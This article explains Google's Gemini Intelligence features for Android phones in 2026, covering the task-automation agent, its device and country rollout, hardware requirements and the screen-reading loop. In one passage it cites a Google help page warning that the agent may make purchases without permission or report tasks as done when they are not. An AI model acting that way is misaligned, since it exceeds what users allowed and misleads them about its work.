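# Gemini Intelligence: Google's AI features for Android phones

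## What Google announced in May 2026

Gemini Intelligence is Google's name for a set of AI features on high-end Android phones. Google announced it on 12 May 2026 at The Android Show, an event streamed a week before Google I/O, the company's yearly developer conference. The features carry out tasks in other companies' apps, turn unpolished speech into finished text, build home-screen widgets from a description and fill in forms using personal data. They use Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which shares its name with the company's assistant app. The first features reached phones in July.

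Gemini Intelligence is only partly on-device AI. For task automation, the feature Google put first, the phone opens and displays the app, but software in Google's data centres works out where to scroll, tap and type. Li reported this in *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* when an early version came out in March.

### The slogan

Sameer Samat, who runs Google's Android business, said in the keynote, "We're transforming Android from an operating system into an intelligence system" (Gulf News, *Google is shifting from assistant-style AI to autonomous agents that execute tasks*, 2026). Most of the coverage repeated this line. He explained that it meant understanding the user's context, anticipating their needs and getting things done for them.

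Android is still an operating system, the software that runs a device's apps and manages its hardware. PhoneArena's opinion piece *Is Android still an operating system?* (2026) called the slogan mostly marketing. That seems fair for the May announcement, in which Google presented a group of features for its most advanced devices without replacing any of the underlying software.

The part about anticipating needs also overstated what the main feature does. Task automation, the main feature, starts when the user gives a command and stops when the task is finished, so Gulf News was wrong to describe it as acting "instead of waiting for prompts". The unprompted part of Gemini Intelligence was Magic Cue, an existing Pixel feature that offers suggestions drawn from the user's data. Google has since renamed it Proactive Assistance. The main announcement barely mentioned it, but *Android's Agentic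 Future*, a Google post on privacy from the same day, listed it among the Gemini Intelligence features.

### What Google showed

Task automation turns Gemini into an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Asked about getting to the airport, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens a ride-hailing app, enters the destination, picks a type of ride and sets the pickup time. After each step, the agent has to check the new screen before choosing the next tap, because the app may have shown a menu or an error message. Google's version leaves the last step to the user. Li reports in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* that Gemini prompts the user to open the app and press the order button.

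Agents also fail differently from chatbots. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence, which the reader can ignore. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a help page, warns of wrong quantities in the shopping cart, purchases without permission and tasks that Gemini reports as done when they are not. (Google also has a separate product with the confusing name Gemini Agent. It works in a web browser that runs in the cloud, and in March only subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan could use it.)

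In the main announcement, *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Brooks (2026) promised to extend automation beyond ordering meals and rides. Her examples were booking a front-row bike in a spin class, and finding a course syllabus in Gmail and then adding the books it lists to a shopping cart. The second is harder because Gemini has to use information from one app to act in another.

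Users would also be able to start a task from content on the screen or in a photo. With a grocery list open in a notes app, a user could long-press the power button and ask Gemini to fill a delivery cart. Gemini could also use a photo of a travel brochure to search Expedia for a similar tour for six people.

The other features need less explanation, and most of them extended something Google already had:

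- Gemini in Chrome, due on Android in late June, summarises and compares web pages. Its "auto browse" function does chores on websites, such as booking an appointment or reserving a parking space. Auto browse already existed in Chrome, and the news was its arrival on Android.
- Autofill with Google would fill in more of the small boxes in forms, both in apps and in Chrome, with details from the user's connected apps. Kantra (2026), in *Android's new Gemini AI acts on your behalf. Here's the catch*, gave passport and licence-plate numbers as examples. The feature relies on Personal Intelligence, Google's opt-in use of data from Gmail and other services, which Google had introduced in some countries a few months earlier, as heise online's *Google introduces Gemini Intelligence for Android* pointed out. Users have to switch on the link to Autofill separately.
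- Rambler is a new kind of voice input in Gboard, Google's keyboard. Gboard could already take dictation word for word; Rambler drops the "ums", applies corrections that the speaker makes along the way and copes with two languages in one message.
- Create My Widget builds a home-screen panel from a description in ordinary language. Google's examples were three high-protein recipes every week, and a cyclist's weather panel with nothing but wind speed and rain. Android has had widgets for years, but until now a developer had to make each one in advance. heise online hinted that the phone maker Nothing had got to user-generated widgets first.
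- A new visual design, an extension of the Material 3 Expressive style that came with Android 16, uses animation to show when Gemini is listening or working. In Gboard, for instance, a waveform runs the full width of the keyboard.

### What was already on phones

Google had first announced task automation about eleven weeks earlier, on 25 February 2026, the day Samsung presented its Galaxy S26 phones in San Francisco. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) introduced it as a beta for the S26 series and Google's own Pixel 10 and Pixel 10 Pro, at first in the United States and Korea. The beta covered selected food, grocery and ride-hailing apps. It already included much of what Google described in May: the long press on the power button, the notifications that let the user watch or interrupt, and the virtual window, a separate screen environment in which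 Gemini operates the app while the user does something else.

The feature was released in March, first on the Galaxy S26 and then on Pixels. At first it worked with six apps: Uber, Lyft, Uber Eats, DoorDash, Grubhub and Starbucks. Ars Technica's *Android is getting a big AI overhaul in 2026* (2026) called it "a very frustrating experience at launch". Brooks wrote that Google had since spent months tuning the feature so that "every interaction feels seamless". This was the company's description of its own product, and she gave no success rates.

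Google's May announcements for task automation were a wider range of apps, the use of screens and photos as part of a request, and a new name. The wider range did not arrive until 22 July, when *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026* (Shroff, 2026) announced support for more than 40 apps, including ones for shopping, restaurant reservations and event tickets.

On 12 May, Google told app developers that Gemini could operate their apps without any change to their code. Developers who wanted more control could use AppFunctions, an Android interface that lets an app offer named actions for an assistant to call directly. Google had already presented AppFunctions to developers in February (Google, 2026).

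9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence brings gen UI widgets, Gboard ‘Rambler’ to Android* called Gemini Intelligence an "overarching name" for a series of features. The analyst Weinbach (2026), in *The Android Show 2026*, called it "a public label for an evolving set of premium Android features". He thought the label mattered more than any single feature because it gives Google and the phone makers a common standard to build towards, and gives Google some leverage over manufacturers whose phones vary widely in quality.

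Later developments fit his description. By November, Google listed Gemini Notebook, the research tool formerly called NotebookLM, among the Gemini Intelligence features. Gemini in Chrome was not on the list, and the new Autofill was still "coming soon". The features on a phone with Gemini Intelligence may therefore change from month to month.

### Apple and Samsung

The name recalls Apple Intelligence, which Apple (2024) had introduced as "the personal intelligence system" for its devices, and Reframed's *Android’s Gemini Intelligence update is as much about platform consolidation* (2026) found the positioning nearly identical. Apple had still not delivered the more personal Siri it showed in 2024. A week before The Android Show, it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action that accused it of advertising AI features that did not yet exist, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.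 AppleInsider (2026) suspected Google of trying to get ahead of Apple's June conference, though it acknowledged that Google's events always come first. The two companies were also partners. In January, Google (2026) and Apple had announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. On 8 June, Apple (2026) presented Siri AI, with actions across apps, awareness of what is on the screen and, on Apple's newest devices, dictation that comes out as polished text. These features were close to what Google had shown four weeks earlier. Apple planned to release Siri AI as a beta later in the year. Samsung's phones were among the first to get Google's features, but Samsung also promoted its own. At the S26 launch, Samsung's *[Galaxy Unpacked 2026] Highlights From Galaxy Unpacked* (2026) gave most prominence to Galaxy AI and a new version of its assistant Bixby. Galaxy AI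 included Now Nudge, a tool that makes suggestions from the context of a conversation. Samsung had also built an agent from the AI search company Perplexity into several of its apps, so the Galaxy S26 had assistants from three companies.

### On the phone or in the data centre

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, and producing each word takes arithmetic on many of them. A phone running one has to hold those numbers in memory and do the arithmetic on battery power, so an on-device model, such as Google's Gemini Nano, has to be small. A cloud model runs on specialised chips in a data centre and can be many times larger.

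The larger model is more capable than Gemini Nano, especially on long or unfamiliar tasks. Gemini Nano can summarise a phone call, a use that Google's *Android is reimagining your phone with Gemini* described at the time of the Pixel 9. Finding the right button in an unfamiliar app twenty times in a row is much harder.

A model on the phone can be faster for short jobs because it doesn't wait for a network, and it can also work without a connection. For long jobs, a data centre can be faster because its chips can more than make up for the delay in sending the request.

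Google pays for the machines that handle cloud requests, whereas an on-device model runs on hardware the customer has already bought. That is probably why the March beta had daily limits. According to Li's report, these were 5 requests on a free account, 12 or 20 on the cheaper subscriptions, and 120 on the plan that cost $249.99 a month.

Models that run on the phone offer more privacy because the user's data need not leave it, while the stronger cloud models require that data to be sent to Google's servers, as heise online's *Google* explained. Google's attempt at a middle way is Private AI Compute, a sealed-off part of its data centres. Google's *Private AI Compute* presents it as a place for sensitive information that people would expect to stay on the phone. Magic Cue uses Private AI Compute together with Gemini Nano.

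Google was vague about how Gemini Intelligence divides its work between on-device and cloud models. Kantra reported that Google told journalists at the briefing it would pick "whichever combination of technologies" gave the best results while protecting privacy and security. She took this to mean that the split would vary by feature. Android Authority's *Google's making its biggest push yet for putting Gemini to work* (2026) described something more like a switch, in which Gemini Nano handles the requests it can and cloud models handle the rest. Google also did not name the exact models, although Samsung had said in February that Gemini 3 powered the preview on its phones.

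The reporting is clearer on task automation. Google's February post said the app runs in "a secure, virtual window on your phone", which keeps Gemini away from the rest of the device. Li reported that the cloud processes what appears in that window, so the contents of a food order or a ride booking leave the phone while Gemini works on it, even though Google's wording sounds like local processing. In its privacy post, Google did not promise to use Private AI Compute for task automation. It listed that technology among the protections for proactive features such as Magic Cue, and for many of the remaining features it cited the infrastructure that already protects its other products.

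The small model still affects which phones can run Gemini Intelligence. Three days after the show, Android Authority (2026) reported that a device needs 12 GB of memory, a flagship chip and Gemini Nano version 3 or later. These requirements exclude Google's own Pixel 9 series.

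## Which phones and countries received it, and when

In May, Brooks promised to release the features in stages, first on the newest Galaxy and Pixel phones over the summer, then on watches, cars, glasses and laptops later in the year. The summer release was smaller than the announcement suggested. On 22 July, Google released only one feature, the wider version of task automation, on three folding Samsung phones launched that day. Li noted in *Gemini Intelligence and Gemini Nano 4 launch with Galaxy Z Fold 8* that Create My Widget, Rambler and the new Autofill were still to come.

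Rambler and Proactive Assistance followed on 12 August with the Pixel 11. Sood (2026) writes in *The Pixel 11 series is getting its own taste of Gemini Intelligence* that Proactive Assistance can bring up live flight details or a calendar prompt during a chat in Google Messages. The first laptop designed for Gemini Intelligence, the Googlebook, came out in October, according to Newsroom America's *Gemini Intelligence Expands to Motorola and Pixel 10* (2026).

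The Pixel 10 was Google's newest flagship when Brooks wrote her post, but its owners had only the task automation beta until 10 November, when they got more features. That day Google also named the first phone from a third manufacturer, the Motorola Signature 27, and made task automation available in the UK, India and Japan.

| Date (2026) | Feature | Devices | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| March onwards | Task automation, beta with six apps | Galaxy S26, then Pixel 10, 10 Pro and 10 Pro XL | US and Korea (Pixel: US only) |
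| 22 July | Task automation with more than 40 apps | Galaxy Z Fold 8 Ultra, Z Fold 8, Z Flip 8 | US and Korea |
| 12 August | Rambler, Proactive Assistance, the wider task automation | Pixel 11 series | Varies by feature |
| October | First laptop designed for Gemini Intelligence | Googlebook | Varies by feature |
| 10 November | Rambler | Pixel 10 series, Motorola Signature 27 | Varies by feature |
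| 10 November | Task automation, still a beta | Pixel 10, Pixel 11, Galaxy S26 | UK, India and Japan added |
| Weeks after 10 November | Create My Widget | Gemini Intelligence phones, Pixel Watch | Varies by feature |

Shroff explained in a footnote to the July announcement that the figure of 40 apps combines those supported in the United States and in Korea, so a user in either country may have fewer.

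Google's availability dates can also be earlier than the date a phone goes on sale. Google described Rambler as "now available" on the Motorola Signature 27 nine days before Americans could pre-order the phone. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, found neither a price nor a shipping date in Google's post or on Motorola's American product page.

The rollout to other devices was uneven. The Pixel Watch 5 had proactive suggestions when it launched in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches five new Pixel devices, array of Gemini Intelligence features* (2026). In November, Google was still promising them "soon" for Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. Google now advertises Gemini Intelligence on "phones, watches, laptops, and cars", a list that omits glasses, which Brooks had promised for 2026.

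### Did the Galaxy S26 get it in the summer?

Newsroom America and Rijo both reported that Google's November post included the Galaxy S26 among the devices that received Gemini Intelligence over the summer. But on 27 August, Li wrote in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that it "remains to be seen" whether the S26 or the Pixel 10 would officially get it.

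The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the feature from the name. The S26 had task automation from March, two months before the name Gemini Intelligence existed, and a summer version of Google's help page still listed the S26 and Pixel 10 as the supported phones. Li must therefore have doubted whether Google would put the S26 under the new label and give it the new features, not whether the phone could run task automation. Google had settled the label by November. It may have done so in September, or it may have counted the existing beta retroactively.

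The second possibility would be a little odd, because the Pixel 10 had the same beta and Google counted that phone as a November addition. In any case, S26 owners got less of Gemini Intelligence than Pixel 11 owners did. The November announcement did not list any Samsung phone for Rambler.

### What Google asks of a phone

The requirements come from a footnote on Google's Gemini Intelligence page. In May it listed eight, in shorthand for phone makers. It included no reasons for them, so the purposes given here are partly inference.

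- 12 GB of memory or more, to hold the on-device model alongside Android and whatever apps are open. Apple asks for 8 GB for Apple Intelligence, as Thurrott's *Google Details Strict Hardware Requirements for Gemini Intelligence on Android* pointed out.
- A "qualified" chip, which the May version glossed as a flagship chip. Speed matters most for features that have to keep up with a person talking or typing. Google did not publish a list of qualifying chips with the footnote.
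- Gemini Nano v3 or later, with AICore, the Android component that stores the small model on the phone and runs it for other software.
- Five Android upgrades over the life of the phone, so that it stays eligible for features that depend on later versions of the system.
- Six years of security updates, at least once a quarter. This is easier to justify than some of the other items, since an assistant that can read Gmail and operate a shopping app is a worthwhile target for attackers.
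- Support for AVF and pKVM, Android's technology for protected virtual machines. A protected virtual machine is a sealed-off computer inside the phone, with memory that the main Android system cannot read. It can handle private data even if someone has broken into Android itself. The name invites confusion with task automation's virtual window, but the footnote makes no link between the two.
- Quality targets. The phone must pass a test suite on Android 17 or later before launch, and afterwards meet targets for such things as its crash rate. Google plans stricter enforcement in 2027. An agent that is halfway through an order when the phone crashes is worse than no agent, so there is a practical reason for this one too.
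- The latest "media performance" standard, covering spatial audio, low-light photography and high-contrast video, plus regular graphics updates for games.

The memory, chip and Nano requirements directly affect whether a phone can run the features, and the virtual machine requirement may too. Spatial audio has no obvious role in a task like ordering a pizza, and the update promises and media standard mostly describe a well-made, well-supported expensive phone. That fits Weinbach's view that Google uses the label to hold manufacturers to a common standard.

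In May, 9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence has high Android spec requirements* mentioned leaks that the basic Pixel 11 might drop to 8 GB of memory. The phone went on sale with 12 GB, at $899. The requirements may have affected Google's plans, or the leaks may have been wrong.

### The Nano requirement that came and went

The item about Gemini Nano v3 appeared in Google's list in May. Li found that by 22 July Google had replaced it with "Nano models on device AI", without a version number, and had dropped the word "flagship" from the chip requirement. The list he printed also lacked two earlier items, one on Android upgrades and virtual machines and the other on security updates. In late August he found all eight items back on the list, including the one about Nano v3.

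Google has since returned to the short list. The version of its main page that includes features from the November announcement lists six items and no Nano version. A version of its Indian page from before task automation reached India also listed six.

Google may have been using a long and a short footnote on different pages and swapping them when somebody updated a page, rather than changing its mind three times in six months. The edits had no visible effect on which phones qualified. Every Google and Samsung phone in the rollout appears in Google's developer documentation with Nano v3 or v4, and no v2 phone joined the rollout while the requirement was missing. For anyone choosing a phone, v3 is probably the minimum to assume, even when the page doesn't mention it.

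### The phones left out

The best-known phones left out are the Pixel 9 series, the Galaxy Z Fold 7, the Galaxy S25 series and the Pixel 10a. Documentation that 9to5Google reviewed in May listed the Pixel 9 series and the Z Fold 7 under Nano v2. The S25 series was on neither the v2 nor the v3 list, and TechRadar thought it probably would not qualify. The Pixel 10a, Google's cheaper model, has too little memory. Tech-ish (2026) also listed the OnePlus 13, the Xiaomi 17 and the Honor Magic 7 Pro as left out.

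These predictions all relied on the same footnote, so their agreement in May was weaker evidence than it seemed. 9to5Google also warned that the documentation concerned the Prompt API, through which app developers send their own instructions to Gemini Nano, and might not show which phones could run the model. But the predictions have been right so far, as Google named none of these phones in July, August or November.

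Having Nano v3 was not enough either. The same documentation listed 19 phones with v3 from seven brands other than Google and Samsung, including the OnePlus 15, the Oppo Find X9 and an earlier Motorola Signature, but Google's November announcement included none of them. Some presumably didn't meet the memory or chip requirements, but probably not all of them.

There is a reasonable case that Google left out the Pixel 9 for technical reasons rather than to sell new phones. Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence exposes the problem with Google's 7-year Pixel promise* traced the cause to the part of Google's Tensor chips that runs AI models. The Pixel 9's chip reused this part from the previous generation, whereas Google rates the Pixel 10's version as 60% faster. The writer also installed a developer preview of AICore on a Pixel 9-generation phone but could not get v3 or v4.

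The case is weaker than it looks, though. The same article noted that the vivo X200, another manufacturer's phone, which it dated to 2025, did support v3. It also said that Google could in principle deliver newer models to older phones through updates, and that Google had not explained what prevented this. Manufacturers may also be held back by the work of adapting a model to each chip, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the reason is that work or unwillingness.

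The technical explanation is weakest for task automation. Li reported that the cloud does the processing, so the version of Gemini Nano on the phone should make little difference to how well Gemini finds the order button. The phone does need enough memory to run an app in the virtual window while the owner uses another. That might rule out the Pixel 10a, but not obviously the Pixel 9, whose exclusion 9to5Google attributed to one specification, Nano v3.

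Qualifying phones also differed in which features they received. In late August, Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) noted that Samsung's new foldables lacked Rambler even though they had Nano v4, the newest version. (It also listed Create My Widget as a feature of the Pixel 11, but that feature had not yet come out.) Insufficient memory is an unlikely reason, since the foldables had 12 or 16 GB. Zack gave a simpler reason in *7 can't-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*, where she included Rambler among the features "you'll find first on Pixel". Three months later Rambler came to the Pixel 10, which had been on the v3 list, so it had never needed the newest model unless Google had moved that phone to v4 in the meantime without announcing it.

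Google's executives openly used these features to sell phones. The Next Web's *Pixel 11 puts Gemini in the operating system* reported that Rick Osterloh, who runs Google's devices business, compared the Pixel with the iPhone and told CNBC that Rambler and other features were "unique to Android and Gemini Intelligence".

Hardware probably explains why some on-device features would run badly or not at all on a Pixel 9, but it doesn't explain why task automation is missing there or why Samsung's newest phones had to wait for Rambler. Those look like product decisions, perhaps combined with ordinary software delays. Google promised Pixel 9 owners seven years of Android updates, but that promise doesn't cover the features Google now advertises most.

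### Countries, and the European Union

Until November, task automation worked only in the United States and Korea. It was in English only, even in Korea, according to the summer help page, and it did not work on Pixel 10 phones there. In November it expanded to the UK, India and Japan. Users must be 18 or over in all five countries.

For the other features, Google mostly writes "select countries and languages" without listing them. Williams (2026), in *Google expands AI features to more Android phones*, found no African countries in the November post and no rollout schedule for the rest of the world. Create My Widget has its own country limits.

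None of the five countries with task automation is in the European Union, but Google still sells phones there under the Gemini Intelligence name. Its Irish store offered €230 off the Pixel 11 in a Black Friday sale and described the phone as "Designed for Gemini Intelligence. Less tapping, more living," although task automation was not available in Ireland. The German data sheet for the Pixel 11 (Google, 2026) limits AI features to selected countries and languages without naming them, so German buyers can't tell from it whether features such as Rambler will work.

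Gemini Tasks, formerly Gemini Spark, is a separate product with a more recent rollout. It is an agent in the Gemini app that can make purchases, arrange travel and phone businesses, and it is easy to confuse with Gemini Intelligence because their names and purposes are similar. On 3 December, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported that Google had extended Gemini Tasks from six countries to 184 more markets, with Europe left out.

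Simons attributed Europe's absence to privacy regulation, but qualified this with "ostensibly". Privacy regulation can't be the whole reason task automation on phones is missing there, because the UK has the feature and British data protection law still follows the EU's closely. EU rules on rival assistants' access to Android may also be a factor. Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president who announced the expansion of Tasks, wrote that the company was "hoping to enable it for Europe next". He gave no date and was referring to Tasks, so his reply gives little indication of when Gemini will be able to operate apps on a Pixel 11 in Europe.

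## How Gemini carries out tasks in other companies' apps

In one example Google gave in May, Gemini turns a grocery list in a notes app into a delivery cart. Suppose the user wants to order the items from Blinkit, a grocery delivery app in India. With the list open, the user long-presses the power button and asks Gemini to add everything to a Blinkit cart. Gemini takes the items from the screen, so the user doesn't have to read them out.

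The user can also start a task in the Gemini app or by saying "Hey Google". 9to5Google reported in July that the long press also works on the small outer display of Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 8.

### Connected Apps or the screen

Gemini links directly to some services, called Connected Apps, and works with them in the background without using their apps' screens. For other services, it uses screen automation, opening the app and tapping through it as a person would. According to Google's help page, Gemini uses a Connected App whenever one can do the task. If the user hasn't connected the service yet, Gemini offers to connect it.

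Gemini places Blinkit orders by operating the app on screen. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, had Gemini add a few groceries there in November, after the feature reached India. At Safeway, Gemini would handle the same list through a Connected App. Google announced Target and the grocery chains Albertsons, Safeway and Shaw's as new Connected Apps on 20 November, according to Schenck (2026), in *Gemini’s latest Connected Apps additions include Target and major grocery chains*.

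Users have little choice between screen automation and Connected Apps. According to the help page, screen automation doesn't work on any app that is available as a Connected App, so someone who doesn't want to link a Safeway account to Gemini apparently can't have Gemini tap through the Safeway app instead. The two features have separate settings, so a user can turn off screen automation and keep Connected Apps.

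In principle, direct links should work better than screen automation because they involve far fewer steps and no buttons to misread. Android's AppFunctions interface should have the same advantages. Singh found that Google's own services, which all have direct links, worked perfectly, but with other companies' apps he found screen automation "surprisingly less frustrating" than the connectors. This is one reviewer's impression, but it suggests that Google's preferred method doesn't always give the better result yet.

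### The plan and the permission

Gemini may prompt the user for more details before it starts, such as which size of milk to buy. It then creates an action plan. If the plan needs approval, the user can confirm it or type a change.

The first time Gemini tries to operate Blinkit, Android shows a permission dialog. This is handled by Computer Control, an Android framework that lets a preinstalled assistant operate other apps. According to Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control*, the assistant requests a session for up to six apps, which it can use one after another, and Android asks the user whether to allow the session. Only one session can run at a time, so Gemini can't fill a grocery cart in one app while it books a taxi in another.

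Singh got a small pop-up for each new app. Google's help page describes a setting with three choices: always allow, ask every time, or do not allow. Singh couldn't find the setting on his Pixel 10, even with the latest update, and he could only tell whether he had the feature by asking Gemini to do something.

### The virtual window

Once permission is granted, Android opens Blinkit in the virtual window. Google's developer guide compares this to casting, where an app runs on the phone but its picture goes to another display. Here, the other display exists only in software.

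Gemini uses the copy of Blinkit already on the phone, so it can use any account the user is signed in to and any saved delivery address. A request like "reorder my last coffee" can also work because the app has the order history.

Five months before the release, Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) described much of the design, inferred from code in a beta version of Android. The framework builds on a service that Google added in Android 13 to create extra displays and stream apps to other devices, such as Chromebooks. An earlier Google demonstration, part of a research project called Astra, recorded the phone's main screen and sent taps to it instead of using an extra display. This kept the phone busy for as long as the agent worked, and an incoming call or an alarm could have disrupted the task.

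A separate display avoids both problems. The beta code let the virtual window stay active after the phone locked, as long as the phone was unlocked when the task began. If the finished version works the same way, the user can start a grocery order and put the phone in a pocket.

The user can watch a copy of the virtual window on another display. The reason for using a copy is that an Android app can restart when its display changes size. If the user resized the original, Blinkit might go back to its home page halfway through the order. Taps on the copy still reach the app, so the user can take over.

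### Reading the screen and choosing a tap

Once Blinkit is open, the same cycle repeats until the cart is full or Gemini needs the user:

1. The phone captures the contents of the virtual window and sends them to Google's data centre.
2. A Gemini model there looks at the picture, with the user's request as its goal, and chooses the next action, such as a tap, a scroll or some typing.
3. The phone carries out that action in Blinkit.
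4. The phone captures the new screen, and the model chooses again.

Li reported that only the choice of action happens in the cloud. The phone sends the searches and cart additions to Blinkit's servers, just as it would if the user had tapped.

People may also see the screenshots. In February, 9to5Google found a notice in a test version of the Google app about "trained reviewers" who look at screenshots from these tasks, depending on the user's Keep Activity setting.

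The version released in March still used Gemini 3, according to *Gemini's task automation is now available on the Galaxy S26* (Shaik, 2026). Google has since released newer models, and its help page on screen automation doesn't specify which model the feature uses now.

Google offers developers a similar ability called Computer Use, and its public documentation describes the cycle more closely. The consumer feature may differ in its details. In Schmid's *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (2026), the model receives a screenshot and a goal, and replies with an instruction such as a tap at x = 500, y = 300. These coordinates are on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the screen size, and a small program converts them into pixels. On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, this tap lands 540 pixels from the left and 720 from the top.

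The model's possible actions also include a long press, a drag, a press of the back button and a short wait. Schmid instructs the model to scroll down before deciding that something isn't there. His program stops after 100 rounds if the task isn't finished.

For the grocery list, the first screenshot might show Blinkit's home page, and the model would choose to tap the search box. The next would show an empty search page, and the model would type "milk". The third would show different milks, and the model would have to decide which one the user meant before tapping the button to add it. It would then have nine more items to add.

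### Why a redesigned app doesn't stop it

Android users could already automate apps with tools such as Tasker, but, as Android Authority explained, they had to configure specific actions in specific apps. The simplest kind of automation is a recorded script, which lists the screen positions to tap and the text to type, such as "milk". If Blinkit adds a festival banner to the top of its home page, the search box moves down, and the script taps the banner and carries out the remaining steps on the wrong page. A better script finds the search box by its internal name, so the banner doesn't break it, but it may still fail when a developer changes the name or adds a new screen between steps.

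Gemini looks at the current screen before each decision, so it can find a search box that has moved. It can also handle an unexpected screen, for which a recorded script would have no step. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) describes using Gemini to order a meal through Zomato, an Indian food delivery app. Gemini landed on a screen for switching dark mode on or off, left it, searched for the restaurant, chose the dish and the right portion size, and put the order in the cart.

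The disadvantage is that a large model has to process a new picture in every round, while replaying a script takes almost no computing. If each of the ten groceries took three actions (tapping the search box, typing, and tapping to add the item), Gemini would need thirty rounds. At an assumed three seconds per round, filling the cart would take a minute and a half, not counting scrolling, pop-ups or mistakes.

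According to *Computer Use*, Google's documentation for developers, the model can return several actions at once, which saves rounds when the next screen is easy to predict. But an app also needs time to load after a tap. The documentation's sample code, written for a web browser, pauses for a second after every action.

A script has the advantage of doing the same thing every time. Gemini might find the right button in a redesigned app but still choose the wrong item, such as the wrong milk.

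### Watching, taking over and paying

A notification stays up while Gemini works, and tapping "View progress" opens a shrunken view of the app. When Li described this view in February, it had captions explaining the current step, such as "Setting the pickup time", and buttons to stop the task or take control of it.

Gemini sometimes stops and asks the user to take over, for example to sign in or enter a password. Google tells users to type these details directly into the app and never into the chat with Gemini.

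When the ten items are in the cart, Gemini hands the task back to the user, who checks the order and pays. Both Singh and Siddiqui had to make the payment themselves. If the user ignores the request to finish, the groceries may still be in the cart the next time they open Blinkit. Google has further safeguards for messages and changes of address.

### Gemini Agent and Chrome auto browse

Google has other products that do similar errands, and their names don't make it easy to tell them apart.

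Gemini Agent works on websites, in a browser that runs in Google's data centre. The model that controls the browser also runs in the cloud, so the user doesn't need a recent flagship phone or the shop's app. The remote browser doesn't share the phone's sign-ins, so the user has to sign in to websites there. Google then saves the sign-in cookies for later sessions. Users can delete this data.

In March, Gemini Agent was available only to adults in the United States who paid for AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. One of the page's examples was filling in an order for an iced latte, which the user then only had to confirm. Screen automation could do much the same in the Starbucks app on a free account. Agent had the advantage of being able to run three tasks at once, according to Google's page of usage limits.

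Gemini Tasks focuses more on office work. Singh uses it to draft replies in Gmail, make changes in Google Sheets and watch for emails he is expecting. Gemini Tasks became free in six countries on 17 November (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*).

Auto browse applies the idea of screen automation to web pages in the user's own Chrome browser. It may help when a shop has a website but no supported app. Google had released it to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers by early February, according to CCStartup's *Google wants Gemini to start using your Android apps* (2026). The Android release was due in late June but took longer to reach everyone. Kellen's *Gemini in Chrome is Here For All US Android Users* (2026) dates the full American release of Gemini in Chrome to 18 August. Any Android user in the country could then have Chrome summarise a page, but auto browse still required AI Pro or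 AI Ultra.

### Which apps it works with

Gemini can't operate every app on the phone. In March it supported six, and none was mainly a grocery app, although Google's examples included groceries. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini agent on Android can now use 3rd party apps* had used an Instacart order to explain how a user could take over from Gemini, but Instacart was not among the first six apps.

In July the number of apps rose to more than 40, including the craft marketplace Etsy and the travel service Expedia. Engadget's *Samsung's new foldables come with Gemini Notebook pre-installed* noted that Google did not publish the full list.

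In November, Siddiqui found a list that Google sends to phones of the apps Gemini may operate. On 12 November, the list had 114 entries on the stable version of Android 17, up from 106 two days earlier on the previous release. A test version of Android had another 20. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, a kind of digital seal, so a modified copy from outside the Play Store doesn't qualify.

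Any one person can use far fewer of these apps. Nine are for India, including Blinkit and Zomato, but their rivals Zepto and Swiggy aren't supported. Another 13 are mainly for Japan, according to HelenTech's *Gemini、タスク自動化の対象は現時点で 114 アプリ、日本向けは 13 アプリが確認* (2026). Seven of the most recently added apps are for Australia and Canada, where Google hasn't released task automation.

Being on the list doesn't guarantee that an app works with Gemini. Siddiqui found Microsoft Word and Outlook on it, but Gemini couldn't yet carry out tasks in them. He also found the same list on a Pixel 7a and a Pixel 9 Pro XL, which don't support the feature. So the 114 entries are better evidence of what Google is preparing than of what Gemini can do today. In March, 9to5Google reported that Gemini's settings would show the compatible apps installed on a user's phone. If that setting appears, it would give most people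 a more useful list.

### How much a person can use it

In March, each plan allowed a fixed number of screen automation requests per day. In May, Google replaced the fixed quotas in the Gemini app with an allowance based on computing use.

| Plan | Price per month in March | Screen automation requests per day in March | General Gemini allowance from May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 5 | Standard |
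| AI Plus | $7.99 | 12 | 2 times standard |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 20 | 4 times standard |
| AI Ultra | $249.99 | 120 | 20 or 80 times standard |

The two figures for AI Ultra are for the versions that cost $100 and $200 a month (9to5Google, 2026). The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google calculates usage from the complexity of the request, the features used and the length of the chat.

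Under the March rules, reordering a coffee and filling a cart with forty groceries each counted as one request. Under the new system, the grocery order probably uses more of the allowance because it needs many more rounds with the model. However, Google's table of the new allowances has no separate figure for screen automation. A June version of the help page still mentioned a daily cap on requests, but the same paragraph mentioned a warning about how many were left "for the month". It therefore isn't possible to work out how many grocery orders a free account now covers. Rijo found footnotes in Google's November announcement warning that heavier use of some features may require a subscription.

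Even paying users can't count on a fixed allowance. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* that after allowances reset on 1 December, AI Ultra subscribers complained that theirs had fallen by about 40%. The complaints were about Gemini usage in general, and the figure came from users, not Google.

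## How well the task automation works in tests

In journalists' trials, Gemini usually put together the right order but took much longer than a person would. *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive* describes Johnson's five days of testing for The Verge in March with a Pixel 10 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Gemini took about nine minutes to put together her dinner order, a chicken teriyaki combo from Uber Eats.

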